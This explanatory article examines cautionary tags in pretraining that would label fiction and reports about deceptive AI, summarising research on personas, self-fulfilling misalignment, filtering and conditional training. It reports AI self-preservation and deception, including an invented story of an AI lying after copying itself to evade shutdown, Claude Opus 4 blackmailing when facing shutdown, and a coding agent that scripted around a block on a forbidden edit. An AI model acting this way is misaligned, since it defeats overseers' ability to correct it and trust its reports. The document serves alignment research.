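# Conditional pretraining tags that mark portrayals of deceptive AI as cautionary

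## AI deception in training text and the idea of labelling it

A cautionary tag is a short label that a developer attaches to training text in which an AI system deceives people. It marks the passage as a warning about AI misconduct and as a description of something other than the model being trained. The aim is to let a language model learn about deceptive AI from novels, research papers and news reports without becoming more likely to deceive people. The tag is a form of conditional training, which uses labels in the text to teach a model to distinguish between different kinds of text. No published experiment appears to have trained a model with this exact label on this kind of text, so the arguments for and against it rely on related experiments.

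The text in question looks something like this (an invented passage, but science fiction has many like it):

> "Did you copy yourself to the backup server?" the engineer asked. The system had read the shutdown order that morning, and the copy was nearly complete. "No," it said. "I don't have access to that server."

A language model learns from such a passage by predicting it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. To give "No" a high probability here, the model has to register that the system knows about the shutdown order and has a reason to lie, and that the engineer does not know what it has done. The model thereby learns that AI systems in stories tend to lie when someone threatens to switch them off and then questions them. The training objective does not determine whether this pattern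 applies to a fictional machine or to the model itself.

### Training stages and personas

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of books, articles, code and forum posts. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected data, such as documents about how the finished assistant should behave. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using dialogues, preferences and rewards. Developers would add a cautionary tag during pretraining or midtraining, most simply as a control token, which is a special token placed in the text to mark what kind of text follows.

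The lying system in the passage is a persona, a character with stable traits and values that the model can simulate. A base model can simulate many personas, since predicting the text of a forum thread or a novel involves predicting what the people in it say and do. A developer can also use a base model as a crude assistant by writing a transcript between a user and an "Assistant", possibly preceded by sample conversations, and letting the model fill in the Assistant's lines. The assistant persona is the character that speaks those lines in the deployed product.

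Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that post-training leaves this arrangement in place, selecting and refining one of the many personas that pretraining yields. They do not claim to have originated the idea, which had circulated among researchers for years. Their essay, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, names the idea, surveys the evidence and states it more exactly.

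That statement, as *The persona selection model* sets it out, has four parts. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, and with it a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Post-training updates the distribution, with each training example serving as evidence. The outcome is still a distribution, so chance and context continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears in a given conversation. And to predict what the product will do, one should ask what the Assistant, as the model represents it, would do. The second part has the shape of Bayes' rule. If *h* is a hypothesis about the Assistant, *x* a user's message and *y* the response used in training, then

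P(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *h*) · P(*h*).

Weight shifts toward hypotheses under which the Assistant would have answered *y* and away from the others. Marks and colleagues think it somewhat overstates the evidence to say that fine-tuning is literally nothing but this kind of updating.

The formula is approximate, but it still applies to the shutdown passage. Suppose, for illustration, that a base model gives odds of nine to one for an honest Assistant over one that is helpful but lies to protect itself. Post-training on a request for a cake recipe does not change those odds, because both characters would give the same recipe. Only an example on which they would act differently can change them. Deceptive machines in fiction are often courteous and competent until someone tries to shut them down, so much ordinary post-training dialogue may do little to rule them out. This is an inference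 from the formula, not a measured result.

The evidence for the persona selection model comes largely from fine-tuning that generalised unexpectedly. A model trained to insert unrequested security holes into code also began to say it wanted to harm humans. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century and said that the United States had 38 states. Both results make sense if training a model on a behaviour makes it act more like the kind of character who would behave that way.

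Marks and colleagues give an example that directly concerns a deceptive AI. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and began its private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", planned to keep the subject out of the conversation, and then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer. The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, but the model took the goal itself from common stories about AIs. An AI that sacrifices everything to make paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover, and it is very hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that goal.

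The persona selection model does not imply that the Assistant is a single coherent character, that the language model always stays in character or plays the part well, or that the Assistant explains everything. It also allows for new abilities learned in post-training. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, names two points of lower confidence. Post-training might give a system goals of its own, apart from those of any character it simulates. And since personas come from pretraining, longer and heavier post-training might make future systems less persona-like. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they find it plausible that they will.

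In the forum discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter objected that the theory explains results only after the fact. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so the theory could also have explained the result if the model trained on such code had stayed benign. A co-author replied that the training examples looked egregious rather than careless, and that nobody could have used the theory to explain the opposite result in the bird-name case. The commenter conceded that the bird-name result was harder to explain away. On this evidence, the theory organises known results well but has made few surprising predictions in advance, and a cautionary tag would depend on its ability to predict.

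### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

If the Assistant draws on characters from the training text, the mix of AI characters in that text matters. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (March 2025), Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, concluded that writing about how powerful AI will probably have bad goals could make a model trained on that writing more likely to adopt such goals. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues tested it by pretraining models from scratch with varying amounts of text about AI. They describe the mechanism using the term "alignment prior", which means the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when told to act as a given persona.

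The hypothesis combines two claims about what a model may learn from reading the shutdown passage. It may learn what deceptive AI is like, which is useful if it has to recognise deception in other systems or help people study it. It may also learn that it is such an AI or, more precisely, that the assistant persona is a character of that type. Only the second is misalignment, and a cautionary tag depends on separating it from the first.

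A model can act out a description of a character once it takes on that character's name. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of anyone doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. The shutdown passage also describes a character, under the much broader name of "AI", and one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI.

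Work at Anthropic suggests that what a model learns about how Claude behaves is partly separate from what it learns about AIs in general. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma, such as an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Their explanation is that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it using what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories. Safety training had taught the model to behave better as Claude, but this carried over only partly to AIs in general. The separation was far from complete, since the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was named Claude.

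The same team then changed the expectations directly by training a base model on 14 million tokens of synthetic stories in which AIs behave well. They gave it generic chat training and compared it with a model that had not been trained on the stories. The stories significantly lowered the rate of misconduct, although none of them was written around blackmail or the other situations in the tests. In a larger run that combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that text about AI characters shapes the assistant. The stories changed the model's behaviour even though they were plainly fiction, so presenting bad conduct as fiction may not stop it from carrying over either. To prevent that, a tag would have to do something that a fictional frame alone does not.

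*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a result that fits the theory behind the tag less well. The paper describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about humans. In 100 of them, a helpful character is insulted and then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training, the model did the same to rude users in 16% of test conversations, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories, and never did it to polite users. There was no mention of AI in any of the stories. In preliminary trials, replacing the human characters with AI characters did not significantly increase the effect.

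Whether a character resembled the assistant in manner mattered much more. When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal quirks, the assistant used the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. On this evidence, a model can absorb a trait without identifying with the character, so a tag saying "this is not you" would deny an identification that the transfer doesn't require. The polite machine that lies about the backup server would also be a worse influence than a ranting robot. But these experiments trained finished assistants on small, concentrated sets of examples, mostly in the format of a user asking for a story. When *Story Imprinting* trained a base model on mixtures closer to real pretraining data, the transfer was substantially weaker.

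Some researchers doubt that this matters much in practice. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values, while post-training has a major one. It points out that Claude acts largely as Anthropic trained it to, not like the Terminator, and that even its unintended habits, such as flattery, look like products of what post-training rewarded. It adds that imitation of characters from the pretraining text should matter less as developers spend a growing share of their computing power on post-training. Turner has also been cautious, and Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him calling the hypothesis still "pretty hypothetical".

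Evidence from the Claude models partly supports both sides. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of a scenario in which it faced shutdown. Anthropic now attributes this mainly to the pretrained model. Post-training had failed to discourage the behaviour because nearly all of its alignment data consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the scenario the model acted on its own with software tools. Since Claude Haiku 4.5, after changes to the safety training, no Claude model has blackmailed anyone in that test. Post-training can evidently override what a model learned from stories, at least in the situations it covers. The concern about the shutdown passage is that it could affect behaviour in other situations.

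### Delete, outweigh or label

A developer who takes the hypothesis seriously can handle the passage about the backup server in three ways. They can delete it and all similar text before pretraining. They can outweigh it with text about AIs that answer awkward questions truthfully, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their stories. Or they can keep it and label it, so that the lie appears in training only after a label identifying it as a lie. Turner's 2025 post already listed a version of labelling among the possible remedies.

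Labelling has the largest potential benefit of the three approaches, since the model would keep its knowledge of deceptive AI and lose only the tendency to act on it. However, the label's effect may not last. The model learns the tag in pretraining, but post-training then changes the model with dialogues in which the tag may never appear. The association between the tag and deceptive behaviour could fade, or the behaviour could spread to untagged contexts. A model that has learned to predict deceptive AI after a tag can also still produce that behaviour, and a user might trigger it by typing the tag or by setting a scene that resembles the stories it came from.

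## Why label the text instead of deleting it

Deleting stories about deceptive machines is the simplest of the three remedies, and *Alignment Pretraining* describes the most direct test of it. None of Tice and colleagues' four main models was trained on labelled text, so the experiment compares deleting the stories with outweighing them. Anyone proposing cautionary tags has to justify them against the results of both methods.

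### The four models

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first model was trained on this text unfiltered.

For the second model, the team used a blocklist to remove writing about AI. Some terms excluded a document on their own: fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and technical vocabulary such as "RLHF". The list also excluded documents that mentioned an AI, a robot or a similar entity alongside a word like "kills", "manipulates" or "misaligned". It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which the team replaced with repeats of documents that had passed. The team designed the list to miss as little as possible, so it also caught harmless text, including a report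 on a public meeting about military AI ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. The filtering removed nearly all discussion of AI, favourable or not, so the model's results do not isolate the effect of removing stories about deception.

The third and fourth models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. Other language models wrote these documents in the style of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries. In each document, an AI faces a high-stakes choice. It takes the misaligned action in the third model's documents and the aligned action in the fourth model's, and both sets explain why it didn't take the other action.

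To measure the effect, the team used 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor either faithful to the developers' specification or loyal to the AI's own values while appearing faithful to evaluators. The 2,671 "article" questions came from essays, blog posts and podcasts, and the synthetic documents depict similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents to match them. Small models often choose whichever answer comes first, so the team asked every question in eight formats that covered both orders.

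The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained figures come from runs with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| What the model read about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
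|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered web text | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned text added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned text added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Unfiltered, aligned text added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Filtered, aligned text added throughout | 4% | 4% | 7% | 6% |

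### Before post-training

Filtering lowered the misalignment rate by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Ordinary writing about AI, taken as a whole, seems to make a base model predict worse behavior from an AI.

Adding misaligned text throughout training had a weaker effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the article questions and leaving the textbook rate at 40%. Random answers would score 50%, so this result alone does not show that the model had learned to predict misconduct. Extra models trained on the misaligned documents only near the end of base training provide better evidence. Their rates on the article questions reached 67% when the documents were added in midtraining and more than 73% when they were added in a short additional stage after it.

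Training on aligned text lowered the rate far more than filtering did, to 9% on the article questions and 6% on the textbook ones. Also deleting the rest of the AI discussion lowered it by only a few more points. But the aligned documents closely resembled the test. Models did much worse when Tice and colleagues replaced these targeted documents with general fiction about kindly AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, or with stories about a character that had its own special token. The textbook questions cover many of the same risks as the articles, so they only partly test whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar situations.

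Deletion also had an unwelcome result on a personality test, where the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers suspect that the filtered model answered closer to chance because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

### After post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on more than a quarter of a million pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with aligned text, a gap that was smaller than before but still large. Filtering alone still helped, though less than before, bringing the rate to 28%. When the system prompt gave no role, the model with aligned text chose the misaligned action 13% of the time, slightly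 more often than before post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this rise to a mismatch between their safety examples, which covered harmful requests and toxic language, and the test, which covered deception and power-seeking.

The model given extra misaligned text throughout training changed the most. Its rate on the article questions fell from 51% to 21%, lower than the rates for both the unfiltered and filtered models, and the models ranked in the same order on the textbook questions. The researchers suggest that early exposure to misconduct may have made it easier to suppress in post-training.

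Timing complicates that explanation. Models that read misaligned documents only in midtraining or just after it ended post-training with misalignment rates of 42% and 43%, worse than the unfiltered model. But they had also read about a tenth as many of these documents, so timing wasn't the only difference. The model that read misaligned text throughout was already behaving strangely before post-training. Its misalignment rate dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the proportion of misaligned documents hadn't changed, and the researchers found no obvious fault in their set-up to explain this. A full training run cost about $35,000, and they could not afford to repeat each condition with different random seeds, so the fall to 21% could be partly luck.

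If these results hold up, a story about a lying AI does less harm early in pretraining than near the end of base training. A failed tag would therefore do more harm if a developer introduced the tagged stories in midtraining.

### What a model may lose when the text goes

The suggestion that exposure makes misconduct easier to suppress comes from work on offensive language. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, start from the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A network usually has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and pushing the network away from one concept disturbs others. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as

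E(*i*) = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*(*i*) · *v*(*j*)|,

where *v*(*i*) is the unit vector for that concept. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. In a toy network with twelve features and only four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew.

The team then trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. More 4chan text made the models better at detecting toxic text but also more toxic by default. On one set of prompts, the model trained only on clean text scored 41 out of 100 for toxicity, and the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 50.

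The ordering reversed once the researchers intervened. One method, steering, shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it writes. Weak steering lowered the clean model's score only to 36 but the 10% model's to 16, with little loss in general language ability. Training on preference pairs gave 39 for the clean model and 27 for the 10% model. Ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations left the two almost equal, at 39 and 38. The benefit of the forum text under steering peaked at around 10% and shrank beyond that.

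By analogy, a model trained without any text about AIs deceiving their operators may have no distinct concept of such deception, which would leave developers little to train against. The analogy is loose because toxicity is largely a matter of wording that a classifier can score in a single sentence, while the lie about the backup server is politely worded and is a lie only because of the information the system has.

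The same experiments support keeping the text more than they support labelling it. Li and colleagues compared their method with two that write a toxicity label into the training text and later prompt the model with the harmless label. On the first set of prompts, the labelled models scored 22 and 19, well below the clean model's 41 (lower is better). On the second set, they scored 28 and 30, close to the clean model's 31. The model with unlabelled forum text and weak steering did better on both sets, scoring 16 and 20. Bad text was therefore useful without a label, so anyone arguing for a cautionary tag has to show that it adds something to good post-training on unlabelled text.

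A second argument for keeping the text is that a broad filter removes most of what people have written about which AI actions are acceptable. For example, a model that has never read about reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, may try it less often, but is likely to discover it eventually during reinforcement learning (training by reward). The model would then not know what the behaviour means or how seriously people take it, and might draw a worse conclusion about its own character than a better-informed model would. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

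Losing this text would also make the model less useful. A blocklist that removes every document containing "RLHF" or the name of an AI safety organisation removes most of the research literature on AI risk. A model trained on the remainder would be a poor assistant to safety researchers, who increasingly use AI in their work, and a poor adviser to officials or members of the public who ask about the dangers. The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* could not detect this loss because their seven general benchmarks covered such things as school science, arithmetic and following instructions. The filtered model averaged 48% on these benchmarks and the unfiltered one 49%.

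Filtering might also remove a warning sign. When current models go wrong, they sometimes talk like villains from fiction, which alerts developers to a fault in training. A model trained without those characters might fail in narrower ways that are harder to notice. The same could happen with a tag that worked perfectly, or with a very large amount of aligned text.

### Where deletion works

Deletion has worked best for removing dangerous technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents related to biological threats from the training text. Their most aggressive filter discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored near chance at evaluating answers to biothreat questions when the options were not shown side by side, and their other abilities did not suffer.

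The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. When the researchers trained the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, the filtered models resisted relearning it far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier work had usually broken such safeguards within a few hundred steps. Labelling can't offer this protection, because the model still learns the contents of a labelled document.

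O'Brien and colleagues doubt that the result extends to behaviour. They noticed that other teams who filtered out toxic and generally harmful text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to manipulate. To explain this, they hypothesize that models learn knowledge and propensities differently. On this view, a fact about virology is precise and comes from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. A propensity, such as rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many sources.

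Deceiving an operator looks much more like a propensity. A model needs no specialist knowledge to say "I don't have access to that server", and it can learn to lie from any novel about people. Yet filtering reduced misaligned choices in *Alignment Pretraining*, which suggests that the distinction is not absolute. Deleting the stories may weaken the association between AI and deceit without affecting the ability to deceive, which would reconcile the findings.

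Filtered models can still use information they are given after training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biothreat questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A deployed assistant that searches the web will come across stories and reports about deceptive AI, even if its developer deleted such material from the training data. If the assistant was never trained on any, developers have had no chance to shape how it responds.

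Some writing about AI contains precise knowledge that a deceptive system could use, such as how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. Tice and colleagues point out that such detail could help a model work out when someone is watching it. They suggest that the best approach may sometimes combine adding aligned text, putting existing accounts of misconduct in a new context, and deleting especially harmful documents. A cautionary tag would be one way to provide that context. A developer following this approach would delete a technical guide to evading a monitor but keep the novel with the backup server. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for adding context. Its models read harmful documents with a moral commentary attached and did better on alignment tests than models trained with those documents filtered out.

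Deletion is also useful as a scientific control. If a model seeks power after training on a corpus with no stories about power-seeking machines, it cannot simply be imitating those stories. That would be a reason to train one filtered model for research, even if the developer never released it.

### If post-training decides almost everything

If post-training dominates, as AI Futures Project believes, the choice between deleting and labelling matters little. As further evidence that post-training dominates, the group cites Claude's apparent interest in altruism and animal rights, which Anthropic shares but most internet writers and fictional robots do not. The group also expects misconduct to arise because developers increasingly train models on hard problems with checkable answers, and that training may reward success by any means. Its example is a coding agent at the software company Replit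 that edited a critical file against instructions. When the company blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get around the block and tried to persuade users to make the edit for it. Filtering or tagging stories would not prevent behaviour learned this way.

The group also cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents describing Claude as a habitual reward hacker, and another on documents saying it never reward hacked. The first version cheated more. Every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating, while training that addressed only the format of answers left much of it in place.

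*Alignment Pretraining* provides the clearest evidence against this view. Its models ended 25 percentage points apart despite identical post-training. They largely kept their post-training rates after a further 728 million tokens of training on harmless programming and multiple-choice exercises. Kutasov and colleagues found that, in a small Claude model, the benefit of their documents about Claude's principles also lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

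Other results support the objection. The post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* included no reinforcement learning and little material on deception, so it was a weak test of what post-training can do. With the same system prompt, two publicly available models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time, about as rarely as the model trained with aligned text. They differ from that model in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they reached those rates without added stories about good AIs. A small amount of well-chosen post-training data can also have a large effect. Kutasov and colleagues started with a version of Claude that misbehaved in 22% of their test scenarios and cut this to about 1% with 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas.

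Later training can undo good pretraining too. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and the one pretrained with aligned text fared no better overall. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, in a model the size of o4-mini, the effect of such documents faded as the tests became less like the scenarios in the documents.

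The evidence fits a moderate version of the objection, in which the text a model reads about AI sets a default that ordinary post-training only partly changes. How much a tag could help then depends on how many situations more targeted post-training doesn't cover.

The objection that pretraining text barely affects conduct is also stronger against deletion than against labelling. If it is right, a developer who deletes the literature on AI risk gives up useful knowledge for almost no benefit. A developer who labels it spends some effort finding the passages, which deletion would also require, but the model still knows what they contain. AI Futures Project itself says that if its view turns out to be wrong, AI companies should either leave stories of misalignment out of their training data or give models special instructions not to worry about them.

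## How conditional training works

Labelling stories about deceptive AI helps only if the label changes what the model learns. In conditional training, the model learns a separate distribution of text for each control token through ordinary next-token prediction. Earlier researchers had used control tokens to steer the style of generated text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used them to teach a model about unwanted text without having it imitate that text. The proposal for a cautionary tag is based on their paper.

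### The 2023 algorithm

The procedure has six steps:

1. Split each document into segments. Korbak and colleagues used sentences for prose and single lines for computer code.
2. Score each segment *x*ᵢ with an automatic scorer *R* that gives higher numbers to text people would prefer. For offensive language, the score was minus the probability, according to a classifier, that the sentence was toxic.
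3. Compare the score with a threshold *t*.
4. Put a control token *c*ᵢ in front of the segment: a "good" token if *R*(*x*ᵢ) ≥ *t*, and a "bad" token otherwise.
5. Train the model on the marked text with the usual next-token loss.
6. To generate text, start with the good token and let the model continue.

The loss for a document is

L = −Σᵢ [ log π(*c*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) + log π(*x*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) ],

where π is the probability that the model assigns and *h*ᵢ is everything before segment *i*, including earlier control tokens. The term with *c*ᵢ on the left of the bar measures how well the model predicts the control token. The other measures how well it predicts the segment after seeing that token. Nothing here penalises the model for predicting bad text. Training rewards an accurate prediction of an insult as much as any other accurate prediction, but the insult always comes after a bad token.

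Marking individual segments worked substantially better than marking whole documents, which suggests putting a cautionary tag near the AI's lie and not just at the start of a novel. Korbak and colleagues also left a random 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the model's general ability with almost no downside. When generating text, they set the probability of both control tokens to zero so that the model could not produce the token for bad text partway through and continue from there.

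### What each token selects

Let P(*x*) be the probability of a segment in ordinary text, given what comes before it. By Bayes' rule, the distribution after a good token is

P(*x* | good) = P(good | *x*) · P(*x*) / P(good).

Since the threshold is fixed, P(good | *x*) is 1 for every segment that passes and 0 for every segment that fails. The good token therefore selects the original distribution with the failing segments cut out and the rest scaled up to fill the gap. The bad token selects the part that was cut. Weighting the two by how often each token occurs gives back the original:

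P(*x*) = P(good) · P(*x* | good) + P(bad) · P(*x* | bad).

A model that samples its own control tokens at the rate they appear in the training data will produce the same mixture of text as a model trained without them, so all of the improvement comes from setting the token before generation.

Training only on the good segments would target the same distribution, P(*x* | good), but conditional training also lets the model learn from the bad segments. The same parameters handle both kinds of text, so grammar and facts learned from the bad segments can help with the good ones. The model also trains on good segments surrounded by bad text, such as a calm reply to an insult. A filter that deletes whole documents may remove these segments.

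### The 2023 experiments

Korbak and colleagues studied three kinds of unwanted text: offensive language, personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers, and code that breaks Python's style guide. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, taken from a large public text collection for the first two and from GitHub for the code.

For each task, they compared ordinary pretraining with five methods that use the scores, including conditional training. Filtering drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token in a low-scoring segment. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression, which come from reinforcement learning, give higher-scoring segments more weight in the loss.

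All five reduced unwanted text, and conditional training offered the best overall compromise between clean output and general ability. The ordinary model's samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, while the conditional model's samples, generated after the good token, scored 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. Filtering produced cleaner code, but it cost more general ability than any other method on code and on personal information. (The team measured general ability by how closely a model's output distribution matched that of GPT-3, a much larger model.)

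These scores came from the same classifiers and rule checkers that labelled the training data. A scorer would probably miss the same kinds of unwanted text in the test that it missed in training, so the true rate of unwanted text could be higher than the measured rate.

The conditional models performed about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. They were slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage and, after further training, about as good on a set of language-understanding tasks. They did worse on programming problems, where filtering worked better. Their output was also a little less varied.

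The team then had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts meant to draw out bad text. Over ten rounds, it wrote new prompts modelled on the ones that had worked best so far. On offensive language and personal information, the conditional model's average score stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. However, all the models' scores kept rising through the tenth round without levelling off. The test also favoured conditional training, because the researchers placed the good token before every prompt and blocked the bad one. They didn't test what an attacker could do with the bad token.

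Finally, Korbak and colleagues tested whether the labels had to be present from the start of training. They trained models normally for the first 50% or 90% of training and used labelled text only for the rest. On personal information, labelling throughout gave a score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for labelling the last half and 0.0023 for the last tenth. A model trained with labels throughout also took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a model given labels late reached after one.

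The late models had seen far fewer labels, so this comparison does not separate the effect of labelling earlier from the effect of labelling more. Adding new control tokens to a partly trained model also noticeably reduced both general ability and clean output for about the first 100 million tokens. A developer who introduces a cautionary tag in midtraining, where data is limited, would have to allow for this drop.

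### A thousand passages about shutdown

Suppose a training corpus contains 1,000 story passages in which an AI faces shutdown, and the AI deceives people in 700 of them. Suppose also that a classifier correctly tags 665 of those 700 and wrongly tags 30 of the other 300.

| | Deception | No deception | Total | Share with deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 665 | 30 | 695 | 95.7% |
| Untagged | 35 | 270 | 305 | 11.5% |
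| All passages | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |

A model that learned these frequencies perfectly, without tags, would continue a shutdown scene with deception 70% of the time. With tags, it would do so 95.7% of the time after a tag and 11.5% of the time without one. Bayes' rule gives the same result from the classifier's error rates. It misses 5% of the deceptive passages and correctly leaves 90% of the others untagged, so

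P(deception | untagged) = (0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.035 / 0.305 ≈ 11.5%.

Ignoring the tags gives back the original rate, since 0.695 × 95.7% + 0.305 × 11.5% = 70%.

The remaining 11.5% comes entirely from passages the classifier missed. If it caught only 560 of the 700, the untagged rate would triple to 34%. If it wrongly tagged 90 passages about honest machines rather than 30, the rate would rise only to 14%. A developer who mainly cares about behaviour without the tag should therefore set the threshold low enough to catch nearly every lie, even if it also tags some harmless stories.

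The tag must also help the model predict the text, or the model will not learn to rely on it. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by how much a label reduces uncertainty about the coming text, given the context. In the example, uncertainty about whether the AI will deceive anyone falls from 0.88 bits to 0.34 (a fair coin toss has 1 bit), assuming the tag comes first. If the story has already shown the machine copying itself to the backup server and planning to deny it, the tag adds almost no information, so training does little to teach the model to use it.

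### Tagging both classes or only one

The 2023 method uses a token for each class. In the example, the 305 passages that the classifier passed would carry a good token, and the model would deceive 11.5% of the time after it. If the developer marks every passage, a prompt with no token is unlike anything the model saw in training. If the developer instead leaves a random 1% unmarked, as Korbak and colleagues did, about seven of those ten passages show deception. Passages without a token can then be of either kind, and the model again deceives 70% of the time when the prompt has no token.

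When the label is missing, the model has to infer it from the context. Castillo and colleagues write this as

P(next token | context) = Σ*f* P(next token | context, *f*) · P(*f* | context),

where the sum runs over the possible labels *f*. They point out that the belief about the label then depends on whoever writes the context. A two-sided scheme thus protects a deployed assistant only if the good token is always present, for instance as part of the chat template, the fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is.

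A cautionary tag is normally one-sided. Only the 695 flagged passages are tagged, and the absence of a tag serves as the good token. This is convenient because nobody has to add anything when using the model. The untagged rate is 11.5%.

The drawback of one-sided tagging is that a passage can lack a tag either because it is harmless or because nobody checked it. Suppose the developer runs the classifier on only half of the 1,000 passages. The unchecked half contains 350 deceptive passages, so the share of untagged passages that are deceptive rises to about 56%. In a two-sided scheme, the rate after a good token would stay at 11.5%, because the unchecked passages would carry neither token. One-sided tagging is easier to deploy, but it needs much more complete coverage of the training text.

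In an early example of partial coverage, Google put control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, its 2023 large language model, and got good results on toxicity, according to Korbak and colleagues. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus, Google did not describe the method in enough detail for others to reproduce it. PaLM 2 therefore shows that a major developer tried control tokens at scale, but offers little guidance on how to design a tag.

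### Whether the model should learn to write the tag

The loss in the 2023 algorithm also trains the model to predict the control tokens. With one-sided tags, the model would learn that 69.5% of passages about an AI facing shutdown begin with a cautionary tag. If it could generate freely, it would write the tag at that rate, then continue as tagged passages usually do. Overall, it would deceive 70% of the time, the same as without tags.

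Developers can prevent this by blocking the tag during generation, as Korbak and colleagues did. They can also mask the loss on the tag during training, which means dropping the term log π(*c*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ). The model still uses the tag to predict what follows but never learns to generate it. Either method gives 11.5% in the example. Masking still works if someone runs the model with software that doesn't block the token.

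In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) also masked the loss on their labels, but they did so because training on the label tokens had slightly hurt the model's performance on other tasks in preliminary experiments.

A model that can predict the tag can also be used to detect the kind of text the tag marks, but masking prevents this direct use.

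### SafeLM and tag-guided decoding

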